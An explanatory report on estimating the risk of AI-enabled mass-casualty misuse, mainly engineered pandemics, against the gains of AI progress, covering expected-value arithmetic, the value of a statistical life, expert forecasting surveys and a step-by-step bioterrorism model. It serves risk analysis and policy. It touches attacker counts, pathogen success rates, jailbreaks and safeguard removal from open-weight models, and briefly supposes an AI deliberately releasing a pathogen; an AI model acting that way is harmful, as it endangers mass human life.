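# Weighing the risk of AI-enabled mass-casualty misuse against the benefits of AI progress

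## What is being compared, and in what units

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model can help a biologist troubleshoot an experiment or a programmer find a flaw in software, and it could give the same help to someone who wants to start an epidemic or wreck computer networks. Misuse means people deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In a small literature, researchers now try to quantify the risk of misuse that could kill thousands or millions of people, and to compare it with the benefits that faster AI progress may bring in medicine and economic growth.

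The usual framework for this comparison is benefit-cost analysis, which US agencies use to judge regulations. An analyst adds up what people would pay for the improvements a policy brings, subtracts what the policy costs them, and checks whether the result is positive. The US Environmental Protection Agency cautions in *Mortality Risk Valuation* that a policy can pass this test even if some people lose by it, because the winners only need to be able, in principle, to compensate the losers. Nobody can compensate people killed in an epidemic, so a positive result doesn't settle whether the trade was fair.

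### Expected value and added risk

The expected value of a policy is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Gilson (2026) reports a simple example from the Stanford economist Charles Jones, in which a society that would pay $10 million to prevent one death should pay 1% of that, $100,000, to remove a 1% chance of one death. The arithmetic is the same for large disasters. A 1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people counts as 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though nearly all years would bring no deaths and a year with an epidemic would bring a million.

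The baseline risk is the yearly risk without the AI capability in question, and the added risk is the yearly risk with the capability minus the baseline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The added risk is therefore 1.2 percentage points. Quoting the full 1.5% as "the risk from AI" wrongly includes the baseline, which makes up a fifth of it.

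Added risk also differs from uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI help compared with other available tools. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a laboratory trial would correspond to only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The smaller increase in risk makes sense because an attacker with the necessary skill must also intend harm, avoid arrest and release something that spreads.

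### Medians and means

Forecasting studies mostly report the median, or middle answer, but calculating an expected value requires the mean. The two are close for ordinary quantities but can be very far apart for disasters. If ninety-nine years out of a hundred bring no deaths and one brings a million, the median is zero deaths a year and the mean is 10,000.

The same thing happens across a panel of experts. If five of them put a probability at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from skewing the result, but it also discards whatever that expert knew.

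An expected-value calculation that uses a median instead of a mean can understate the harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Righetti (2025) simulated epidemics started by lone attackers or very small groups with AI help. His central figure, the median of the simulations, is 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range (from the 5th to the 95th percentile) of 1,200 to 305,000. The top 5% of simulations, at 305,000 or more each, add at least 15,000 to the mean. Assigning the rest the lowest values the percentiles allow brings the mean to at least 22,000, and it could be much higher, so using 14,000 as the expected harm would be too low by Righetti's own numbers.

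### The value of a statistical life

Comparing deaths with economic growth requires a common unit, and the one generally used is the value of a statistical life. This is the money value of preventing one expected death, inferred from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of dying. EPA gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The $10 million is what the group would pay for many small reductions in risk, not what any one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

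Jones also uses the round figure of $10 million, but the standard figures at US agencies are now higher. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) sets the Department of Health and Human Services' central value for this year at $14.1 million, with a low of $6.6 million and a high of $21.5 million. Righetti values 12,000 added deaths a year at roughly $100 billion, but at $14.1 million each they would come to about $170 billion.

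US practice also varies. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* criticises EPA for not putting money values on health gains in its recent air-pollution analyses, contrary to the agency's own guidelines.

The unit has limits that matter for catastrophes. EPA describes it as fit for small changes in risk, up to about 1 in 1,000 a year for each person. Ten thousand expected deaths spread over some 8 billion people is a risk of roughly 1 in 800,000 each, far below that limit. A serious chance of losing a large part of humanity exceeds the limit, and multiplying the expected deaths by the unit then gives sums larger than anyone could pay.

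Differences in income and age also complicate the comparison. HHS raises its figure in step with real earnings. Applying that rule across countries would assign a much lower dollar value to a death in a poor country than to one in the United States, which is a good reason to count deaths as well as dollars. If medical gains go mainly to old people while an epidemic strikes all ages, it may be fairer to count years of life. HHS values each year at $611,000, using a 3% discount rate.

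### Three decisions that people confuse

People who ask whether AI progress is "worth the risk" may have different choices in mind, and a number that fits one choice can be badly misleading for another.

A developer deciding whether to release a model should count only the difference that model makes. If attackers can soon get equal help elsewhere, the difference is short-lived. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can easily remove, are about six months behind the frontier. They conclude that a developer setting its danger thresholds should count expected costs over about 6 to 12 months. The benefits of a single release shrink too, because most customers could use another model.

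Delaying frontier progress by a year is a much larger step. A one-year delay here means that frontier progress, with both its gains and its added risk, arrives a year later. No single company can cause such a delay. Jones describes the laboratories as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that the others will continue whatever it does, and that it may be safer than they are.

Comparing a world with slow AI progress to one with fast progress is a different comparison, and no one can choose between those worlds by signing an order. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel in May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive. The median expert gave it a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 2% if progress is slow. That eight-point difference builds up over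 three-quarters of a century between two worlds that would differ in many other ways, and the institute claims only to "partially identify" the added risk. A one-year delay would not reduce the risk by the full eight points.

The institute's slow scenario is a poor stand-in for a pause, because AI in it is still a capable assistant to human workers. A forum post of November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, went further, perhaps too harshly, and objected that the scenario as then worded already described something close to human-level AI.

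### One formula for a delay

For the one-year delay, a single line holds the whole calculation:

net value of a delay = f × (p1 − p0) × L × V − G

- f is the share of the added risk that the delay removes.
- p1 and p0 are the yearly probabilities of the disaster with and without the AI capability, so that p1 − p0 is the added risk.
- L is the mean number of deaths if the disaster happens.
- V is the value per death avoided.
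- G is the gains forgone: the medicine, growth and other benefits that people lose because progress comes a year later.

Everything before the minus sign is the loss, in dollars, that the delay avoids. If AI also protects people, for instance through faster vaccines, the analyst must count this benefit only once, either by lowering p1 or L or by including it in G.

In an example with invented round numbers, the baseline risk is 0.2% a year and the risk with AI is 1.2%, so AI adds 1 percentage point. The disaster kills a million people on average, V is $10 million and G is $60 billion. If every developer stops for the year, f is 1, and the delay avoids 0.01 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $100 billion in expected losses. Subtracting G leaves a net benefit of $40 billion.

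| Invented case | f | Added risk (points) | Loss avoided | G | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer delays | 1 | 1.0 | $100 billion | $60 billion | +$40 billion |
| Others continue, the gains are still lost | 0.5 | 1.0 | $50 billion | $60 billion | −$10 billion |
| Others continue and supply half the gains | 0.5 | 1.0 | $50 billion | $30 billion | +$20 billion |
| Every developer delays, safeguards already in place | 1 | 0.2 | $20 billion | $60 billion | −$40 billion |

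When some developers carry on, f falls, and with these numbers the delay is no longer worthwhile once f drops below 0.6, if G stays the same. That is the standard objection to a unilateral pause. But developers who carry on also keep supplying benefits, so G should fall too. If f and G fall in the same proportion, the net effect of the delay shrinks but keeps its sign. A partial delay stops being worthwhile only if f falls sufficiently faster than G. This is quite possible, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, from anywhere, while the gains depend on hospitals and firms across the economy having good models to use.

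The value of f could be below 0 or above 1. It could be negative if careful developers stop and careless ones take the lead, which is the worry behind Jones's remark about laboratories that think they are safer than their rivals. It could exceed 1 because a year used to build defences might also lower the risk in later years, since forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that fast progress raises risk partly by leaving society less time to adapt.

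V can also change the result. With f at 0.5 and G at $60 billion, the delay produces a net loss of $10 billion, but raising V to the current HHS figure of $14.1 million per death turns that into a net gain of about $10 billion. If G consists largely of lives saved by new medicine, a higher V raises both sides and the effect shrinks. Setting the net value to zero and solving for the risk gives the break-even risk, which is the yearly added risk of death at which the losses from progress equal its gains.

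### Compared with what?

The last row of the table assumes safeguards, which are measures that reduce misuse without stopping progress, such as refusals, limits on access and the screening of DNA orders. In the invented case, they remove four-fifths of the added risk. That is plausible, since experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk survey expected one strict package to remove about nine-tenths. Suppose the safeguards cost $5 billion. They avoid $80 billion of expected loss, for a net benefit of $75 billion, compared with $40 billion for the delay. Once the safeguards are in place, adding the delay avoids a further $20 billion of expected loss but costs $60 billion.

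A delay should be compared with the next-best alternative, because it can be better than doing nothing and still be a mistake. US law has a rule of this kind for costly regulations. As Kearsley recounts, the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act requires agencies to consider a reasonable number of alternatives and choose the least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome one that meets the aim, or explain why they did not.

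The most common mistake is to take p1 from a study that assumes no safeguards and then present delay as the only remedy. A hasty reader could make this mistake with either GovAI study, because Righetti estimates the risk absent further mitigation, and Halstead and Righetti assume open-weight release without safeguards by default. Safeguards may not be enough, though. If open-weight models catch up within months, attackers can use them to avoid the leading companies' safeguards. In the invented example, if safeguards removed only 40% of the added risk, an expected loss of $60 billion a year would remain, and the delay would exactly break even.

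### Why figures for different thresholds do not match

Nearly every probability in this field is the chance that harm exceeds some threshold, and the thresholds vary widely. The forecasting studies above use 100,000 deaths and 10% of humanity, while other forecasting questions use 1% of humanity. Halstead and Righetti note that monetary thresholds range from $1 billion in California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, to more than $100 billion in OpenAI's safety framework, and that there is little consensus on which is right. MIT FutureTech, a research group, calls harm "catastrophic" only if it causes more than a million deaths or, on its economic scale, at least $100 billion in damage.

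| Threshold | Who uses it | Rough equivalent at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | SB 53 | 100 deaths |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | Forecasting Research Institute, for an AI harm event by 2050 | $0.5 billion, or 10,000 deaths |
| More than 100,000 deaths | Forecasting Research Institute, for an epidemic in 2028 | $1 trillion |
| More than 1 million deaths | MIT FutureTech | $10 trillion |
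| 1% of humanity | Various forecasting questions | About 80 million deaths; no sensible dollar figure |
| 10% of humanity | Forecasting Research Institute, for deaths within five years | About 800 million deaths; no sensible dollar figure |

Even a single question can combine thresholds of very different sizes. The panel gave a 62% chance that an event causing either fifty deaths or $100 billion in damage would occur by 2050. At the usual value of about $10 million per life, the $100 billion threshold is 200 times higher than the fifty-death one, so the 62% mostly reflects how easily an event could kill fifty people.

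No fixed factor converts the odds at one severity threshold into the odds at another, because forecasters disagree about how quickly the odds fall as the disaster grows. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament, gives the superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts) a median of 0.8% for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and 0.01% for extinction, an eightyfold drop. The biorisk experts gave 3% and 1%. Which group is more worried also depends on the threshold, since the experts expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000.

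The estimates also have to cover the same period and the same causes. A steady risk of 1.5% a year comes to about 30% over 24 years, so a yearly figure looks small next to a forecast for 2050 that may describe the same risk. The biorisk survey covers human-caused epidemics in general, while Righetti counts only those started by lone attackers or very small groups. Equal sums of money can also measure different things. The $10 billion in the worm study is the damage from a single attack, while the $10 billion in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is the extra damage from cybercrime as a whole.

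Finally, using a survey's threshold as L understates expected deaths. Multiplying the survey's added risk of 1.2 percentage points by its threshold of 100,000 deaths gives 1,200 expected deaths a year, which is a floor because every epidemic the question covers kills more than 100,000 people. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same added risk gives 30,000 expected deaths a year.

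## Asking experts and forecasters how likely an AI-enabled pandemic is

The delay formula requires the probability of a disaster with the AI capability and without it, but there is no statistical record from which to estimate either. No bioweapon is known or suspected to have killed 100,000 people, and language models that can help with laboratory work are only a few years old. Researchers therefore ask experts and forecasters for estimates. Converted to yearly rates, these range from about 0.03% to nearly 5%, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers define a disaster and whom they ask.

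### The 2025 biorisk survey

According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about biorisk between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, participants in workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Most had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

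Respondents first estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. They then estimated the same risk under thirteen suppositions about what AI could do by early 2026. One was that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. That supposition raised the experts' median estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%, and some others had effects of similar size. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar to the experts', although the two groups were far apart in its earlier tournament.

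To assess safeguards, the institute asked experts to suppose instead that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two sets of measures were in place. The first set was closed weights for frontier models and protection against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second was a legal requirement for companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

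Together these measures would lower the forecast risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or 89%. The 0.4% is for the whole package, so it doesn't show how much screening or better refusals would achieve alone. TIME's article gives the 0.4% alongside the better-known 1.5% as if they belonged to one scenario, but the 0.4% is a reduction from 1.25%. The package would also be hard to implement, because Halstead and Righetti estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by only about six months, and TIME noted in 2025 that no law required the DNA companies to screen.

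The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it is the experts' unconditional forecast for 2028, so it already includes the risk from AI possibly passing the test early. Suppose an expert gave early success a 10% chance. That possibility would contribute 0.15 points of the 0.3% (a tenth of 1.5%), which implies a risk of about 0.17% if AI doesn't pass early. The added risk for that expert would be 1.3 points instead of 1.2. The correction is small here, but it grows quickly as respondents give early success a higher chance.

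### A condition that was already true

While the experts were answering, Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study from the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio, was giving AI systems the same virology test. In April 2025 his team found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

The experts' estimate would not necessarily rise from 0.3% to 1.5% once AI achieved the test result. TIME's headline came close to saying it would: "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". That is a fair reading if the experts were thinking only of the test. But an expert who expected the result in the 2030s, and was asked to suppose it for early 2026, may have given 1.5% while picturing a world where AI was far more capable at everything. If the result came when AI was much less capable overall, the same expert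 could reasonably choose a lower number.

A laboratory trial somewhat supports the lower number. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others also had language models from the summer of 2025, a few of which had their biological safeguards removed. In the internet group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group with models, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models gave novices no measurable help in the lab, although models of roughly the same generation had matched expert virologists on a written test.

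In the Forecasting Research Institute's second survey, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's outcome before seeing it. Their median forecast for the group with models was 27%, about five times the true figure. They also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and their median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

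| Supposition | Survey | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | First | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top virology team | First | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | First | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | First | 0.4% |
| None, before the trial results | Second | 0.3% |
| None, after the trial results | Second | 0.2% |
| A repeat trial finds 5% of novices with AI succeeding | Second | 0.3% |
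| It finds 25% succeeding | Second | 0.7% |
| It finds 50% succeeding | Second | 1.3% |

In the rows where half of novices succeed, the two panels' risk estimates are close, at 1.25% and 1.3%, although the panels and tasks differed. The panels seem to agree on how dangerous the world would be if AI made ordinary people competent virologists. How close AI is to doing that remains in dispute. The second panel expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If risk rises in a straight line between the 5% and 25% rows, success at 11% adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk.

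These surveys therefore give a low estimate of about 0.1 percentage points for the added risk and a high estimate of 1.2. At Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 3,000 expected deaths a year for the low estimate and 30,000 for the high one. The low estimate relies on a trial that tested beginners using models now more than a year old, and a trained biologist may gain more from the same advice. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a sharp rise between 2024 and 2026 in the feasibility of AI-generated protocols involving dangerous pathogens. The trial showed that feasible protocols don't guarantee successful experiments, so this finding is a reason to repeat the trial with current models before relying on either estimate.

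Neither survey separates misuse from accidents. The first survey's wording does not exclude accidental laboratory leaks, and the second survey's term "human-caused" covers both leaks and deliberate releases. Some of the baseline risk, and perhaps some of the added risk, therefore comes from accidents.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, an older and larger exercise, gives lower yearly risks, mainly because its forecasts were for a much bigger disaster. It ran from June to October 2022, before ChatGPT existed, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams where they exchanged written reasons and tried to persuade each other. One question was about a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. That is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold in the 2025 survey.

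The table shows the final medians, with the yearly risk that they imply for each period in brackets.

| By the end of | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.25% (0.03% a year) | 1.22% (0.15% a year) |
| 2050 | 1.5% (0.06% a year from 2030) | 8% (0.36% a year from 2030) |
| 2100 | 4% (0.05% a year from 2050) | 10.25% (0.05% a year from 2050) |

The yearly figures are rough, because the difference between the medians for two dates isn't necessarily the median for the years between them. After 2050 the two groups imply the same risk. The experts' higher total for the century comes almost entirely from the years before 2050, especially the 2030s and 2040s, when the yearly risk they imply is about six times the superforecasters'. That period also matters most for a decision to delay AI progress by a year.

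Only 14 of the 80 experts counted as biorisk specialists, and eight of those were graduate students. The organisers feared that discussing still larger disasters might generate dangerous information, so they put those questions in separate surveys before and after the tournament and did not ask for reasons. Seven biorisk experts completed the survey after the tournament. The organisers acknowledge in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that recruitment partly targeted people who study existential risk and that the group does not represent biorisk experts in general.

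The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. Their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, for both states and non-state groups. Yet their median chance of an engineered pathogen killing about 80 million people by then was 8%. Laboratory leaks could explain part of the gap, and the organisers suggest that some experts may have had a deliberate release by an AI in mind. They also suggest, more simply, that people did not connect their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes, in which case the 8% is based on less reasoning than its precision implies.

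Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so their long-range forecasts need to be tested another way. A 2025 check of the tournament's near-term questions was a partial test. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI progress outcomes that later occurred, while domain experts had given 24.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters by more.

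In the laboratory trial, by contrast, both groups guessed too high. Superforecasters predicted that 16% of novices with AI would succeed and virologists predicted 40%, while the true figure was 5.2%. Superforecasters came closer, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The two checks suggest that forecasters underestimate how fast AI improves on tests and overestimate how much that improvement helps novices in the laboratory. The first error would make their estimates of pandemic risk too low and the second would make them too high, and nobody knows which is larger. These results give little support to a blanket rule of trusting superforecasters over experts, or the reverse.

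### One threshold for deaths, money and democracy

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own between rounds. It began in September 2025 with 272 AI experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was in the next five years. For the category of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, they gave catastrophe a mean of 21% if governments and companies add no new measures, and 12% if they take pragmatic ones.

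That 21% is fourteen times the 1.5% from the biorisk survey, but this doesn't show that AI experts are fourteen times as worried as biologists. The 21% covers five years, which works out to about 4.6% a year. The larger difference is that the Delphi study counts as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. At $10 million per death, the damage threshold is a hundredth of the death threshold, and a very expensive cyberattack could cross it without killing anyone.

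This makes the 21% almost useless in an expected-value calculation. The expected damage would be about $4 billion a year if every catastrophe were a $100 billion loss, but about $420 billion a year if every one killed a million people. Intangible harms have no figure. We can't tell from the experts' answers which of these disasters they had in mind, and Saeri and colleagues say respondents may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

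The category is just as broad, running from national programmes for autonomous weapons to a lone attacker with an ordinary chatbot, so even a simple threshold of a million deaths would not isolate pandemics. NDTV Profit reported the figures as the chance of mass casualties or losses above $100 billion, omitting the intangible harm that the definition also includes.

The study helps to rank 24 risks because the experts applied the same severity scale to all of them, although the researchers warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They describe the absolute probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They also chose specialists over forecasters with a measured track record, knowing that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes.

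### How the answers go wrong

The most obvious weakness is the small size of the panels. With seven respondents, the median is the fourth-highest answer, and losing one person can move it a long way. Between the tournament's opening and closing surveys, the number of biorisk experts fell from 14 to seven, while their median estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen rose slightly. The tournament may have made them more worried, or the less worried experts may have stopped answering.

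The makeup of an expert panel matters more than its size. The institute approached about 1,500 experts for the 2025 biorisk survey, and 46 (3%) completed a task that it expected to take between 5 and 15 hours. People who think AI-enabled bioterrorism is far-fetched have little reason to spend that long on it, so the panel probably leans towards concern. Saeri and colleagues had a higher response rate where they could track it (163 of 826 invited experts), but they also accepted volunteers through a public form and had people rate only the risks in their own field.

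One sign of such selection is a wide gap between the forecasts of specialists and generalists. The tournament found a wide gap, but the 2025 survey, which included ordinary molecular biologists as well as the biosecurity community, did not. The two also used different thresholds, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would be to survey a random sample of virologists and pay them enough that sceptics also take part.

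Very small probabilities are hard for anyone to estimate because no one gets feedback on them, whereas weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained. If the true risk of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of going ten years without one. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%, so a decade without an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. This uncertainty showed in the second survey, where a quarter of respondents put the yearly risk at 0.005% or below and another quarter put it at 1% or above, at least 200 times higher. The estimates moved closer together after respondents saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, but agreement based on shared information does not prove the forecasts are accurate.

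The error bars in the 2025 survey's main chart are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how precisely the sample estimates the median answer, not how much the experts disagree, so a bar can be narrow even when experts' answers differ a hundredfold.

When experts forecast a higher risk on the condition that AI gains some capability, the capability may not cause the whole increase. Suppose that AI passes the virology test early mainly in worlds where all of biotechnology is moving fast, with cheaper equipment and more automated laboratories. An expert could then raise the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5% while believing that virology advice from chatbots causes only part of the increase. Forcing every model to refuse virology questions would remove only that part. To estimate it, a survey would have to vary the AI capability alone and hold the rest of the world fixed. The questions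 about safeguards come closer, since they hold AI capability fixed and change the rules around it. But people can still imagine that a world with strict screening laws is better governed in other ways.

In the second survey, the lowest answers consistent with the published quartiles would give a mean of 0.33%, slightly above the median of 0.3%. If the top quarter of the panel averaged 4%, the mean would exceed 1%. The published figures don't show which is closer to the actual mean, and that difference matters more for an expected-value calculation than whether the median is 0.2% or 0.3%.

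Subtracting one median from another can also mislead. For example, three hypothetical experts might put the baseline risk at 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and the risk with AI at 1.5%, 0.4% and 2.1%, respectively. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the real survey, and they differ by 1.2 percentage points. But the two medians come from different experts, and two of the three experts think AI adds only 0.1 points. Researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the added risk for each respondent first, then reporting both the median and the mean of those differences.

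### Why ask at all

A government that allows or forbids a model's release acts as if the risk were below or above some level, even if it uses no number. A written estimate at least exposes its assumptions to criticism. For example, the institute tied the virology condition in its forecast to a named test. Readers could therefore see as soon as the survey came out in July 2025 that the experts had misjudged the pace of AI, and the later trial could show where the test itself was a poor guide.

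*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that nuclear power also relies on expert judgment when nobody can calculate a risk directly. For AI, it proposes asking experts about single steps in a scenario instead of the final disaster. The experts study the evidence, estimate privately, discuss their differences and estimate again. To curb overconfidence, they give a range and their confidence in it along with a best guess. Answers about single steps are easier to check against data, and bad ones are easier to find. Righetti's six-parameter model of bioterrorism follows similar reasoning and combines historical cases with expert judgment. Righetti also co-authored the 2025 survey, so the model is not wholly independent of it.

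Asking experts structured questions doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) doubted that generalist forecasters could estimate how much an AI model helps with one technical step of a cyberattack, and the same doubt applies to a step in virology. They also complained that few people know both AI and the field in question, and that each round of questioning is expensive.

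One response is to ask AI models instead. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the Forecasting Research Institute in September 2026, on which several frontier models forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones. The forecasts update weekly, and the models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Using models avoids respondent fatigue and makes it easy to ask about many thresholds at once. The institute says that the best models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, but that record comes from questions with known answers, and there is no such record for pandemics that haven't happened. Models that search the web may well find the human surveys and repeat their estimates, so an analyst shouldn't count agreement between the dashboard and the 2025 experts as two independent estimates.

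## Building an estimate of pandemic deaths step by step

An expert who puts the yearly chance of a pandemic at 1.5% doesn't have to say how many attackers that assumes, or how competent they are. In his GovAI model, Righetti writes such assumptions down one by one and multiplies them:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

- A is the number of people with the education and money to make an attempt.
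- L is the share of them who could succeed technically, given a working laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also get past the other barriers, such as suppliers' checks and the police.
- R is the share who would try in a given year, which means at least a month of serious effort.
- E is the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths within three years.
- D is the number of people who die if it does.

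The model covers individuals and groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. Righetti chose them because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could increase their chances the most.

### Where the numbers come from

The number of people (A) has the best data. About 2,600 Americans a year earn a doctorate in a relevant kind of laboratory biology. Righetti counts only 16 years' worth of them, because fewer people took such degrees in the past and skills fade. He keeps the 60% with enough money and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives about 87,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after checking private sources. Similar steps give 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or maths ("science graduates" below) and 200 million others.

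For technical success (L), Righetti found only one earlier numerical estimate, in which 12 experts gave highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. Answers to the 2025 biorisk survey imply about 11% for biologists with doctorates and 1% for science graduates. Righetti settles on 20% for the biologists and 1% for the graduates. The success rate depends heavily on persistence. He assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would last a year. The survey answers imply that this 8% would account for 63% of the successes among science graduates. To raise the success rate much, AI would have to help people who would otherwise quit after three to six months.

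The share who get past the other barriers (O) must be a share of the people who have already succeeded technically. They are probably more capable than average, so Righetti sets O above the roughly 20% he takes from terrorism databases. Multiplying the average success rates for each stage, as if they were unrelated, would underestimate the risk.

He gives less detail on how often an attack becomes an epidemic (E), because the subject is sensitive. He estimates 20%, based on a 40% chance that any known pathogen would work, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads. Multiplying these gives 16%, so he has rounded up by a quarter. The 40% also makes outcomes in different years correlated, because if no known pathogen would work, every attempt fails until someone finds a new one that does.

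He estimates deaths (D) from the record of natural epidemics, with an average of 2.5 million and a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million.

### Running the multiplication

For the hypothetical AI case, Righetti supposes that a randomised trial finds that AI raises science graduates' technical success rate by 10 percentage points, and that a panel of security experts rates the attack plans they write with AI help as satisfactory. He also assumes, based on his own judgment, that biologists become twice as likely to succeed, people without science degrees ten times as likely, and both science graduates and others twice as likely to try. The arrows in the table run from the baseline to the AI case.

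| | Biologists | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Technical success (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Past other barriers (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People able to succeed | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Tries per million people a year (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

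Adding up the last row gives 0.0081 attacks a year in the baseline and 0.0568 with AI. Multiplying by the 20% chance of an epidemic gives yearly risks of 0.16% and 1.14%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each parameter from a range, give 0.15% and 1.05%, so the central values reproduce his result fairly well.

Righetti's figures reproduce his published result only if the O row in his results table is read as the share who get through. The table describes it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but his section on that parameter makes clear that this label is wrong. Taking the label literally would raise the AI case to 2.7%. His figure for people without a biology doctorate also varies within the report. It is 33% in the summary table and 26% in the main table, while the text says that he adjusts it upwards to 50%. These figures put the AI case at 1.4%, 1.1% and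 2.0% respectively, and only the 26% fits the published result.

In the simulations, AI increases the number of people able to succeed about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that rarely try. Biologists account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, while science graduates account for 60% of the risk with AI.

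In the simulations, expected deaths are 2,000 a year in the baseline (90% range 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 a year with AI (1,200 to 305,000). Righetti values the 12,000 added deaths at $100 billion a year, using $8.75 million per death. This excludes lost economic output, which he estimates at a further $0.57 million per death.

In a second scenario, AI or some other technology also helps attackers find new pathogens. The yearly risk rises slightly further, to 1.3%, but the epidemics are deadlier, and expected deaths reach about 50,000 a year, with a 90% range from about 4,000 to nearly a million.

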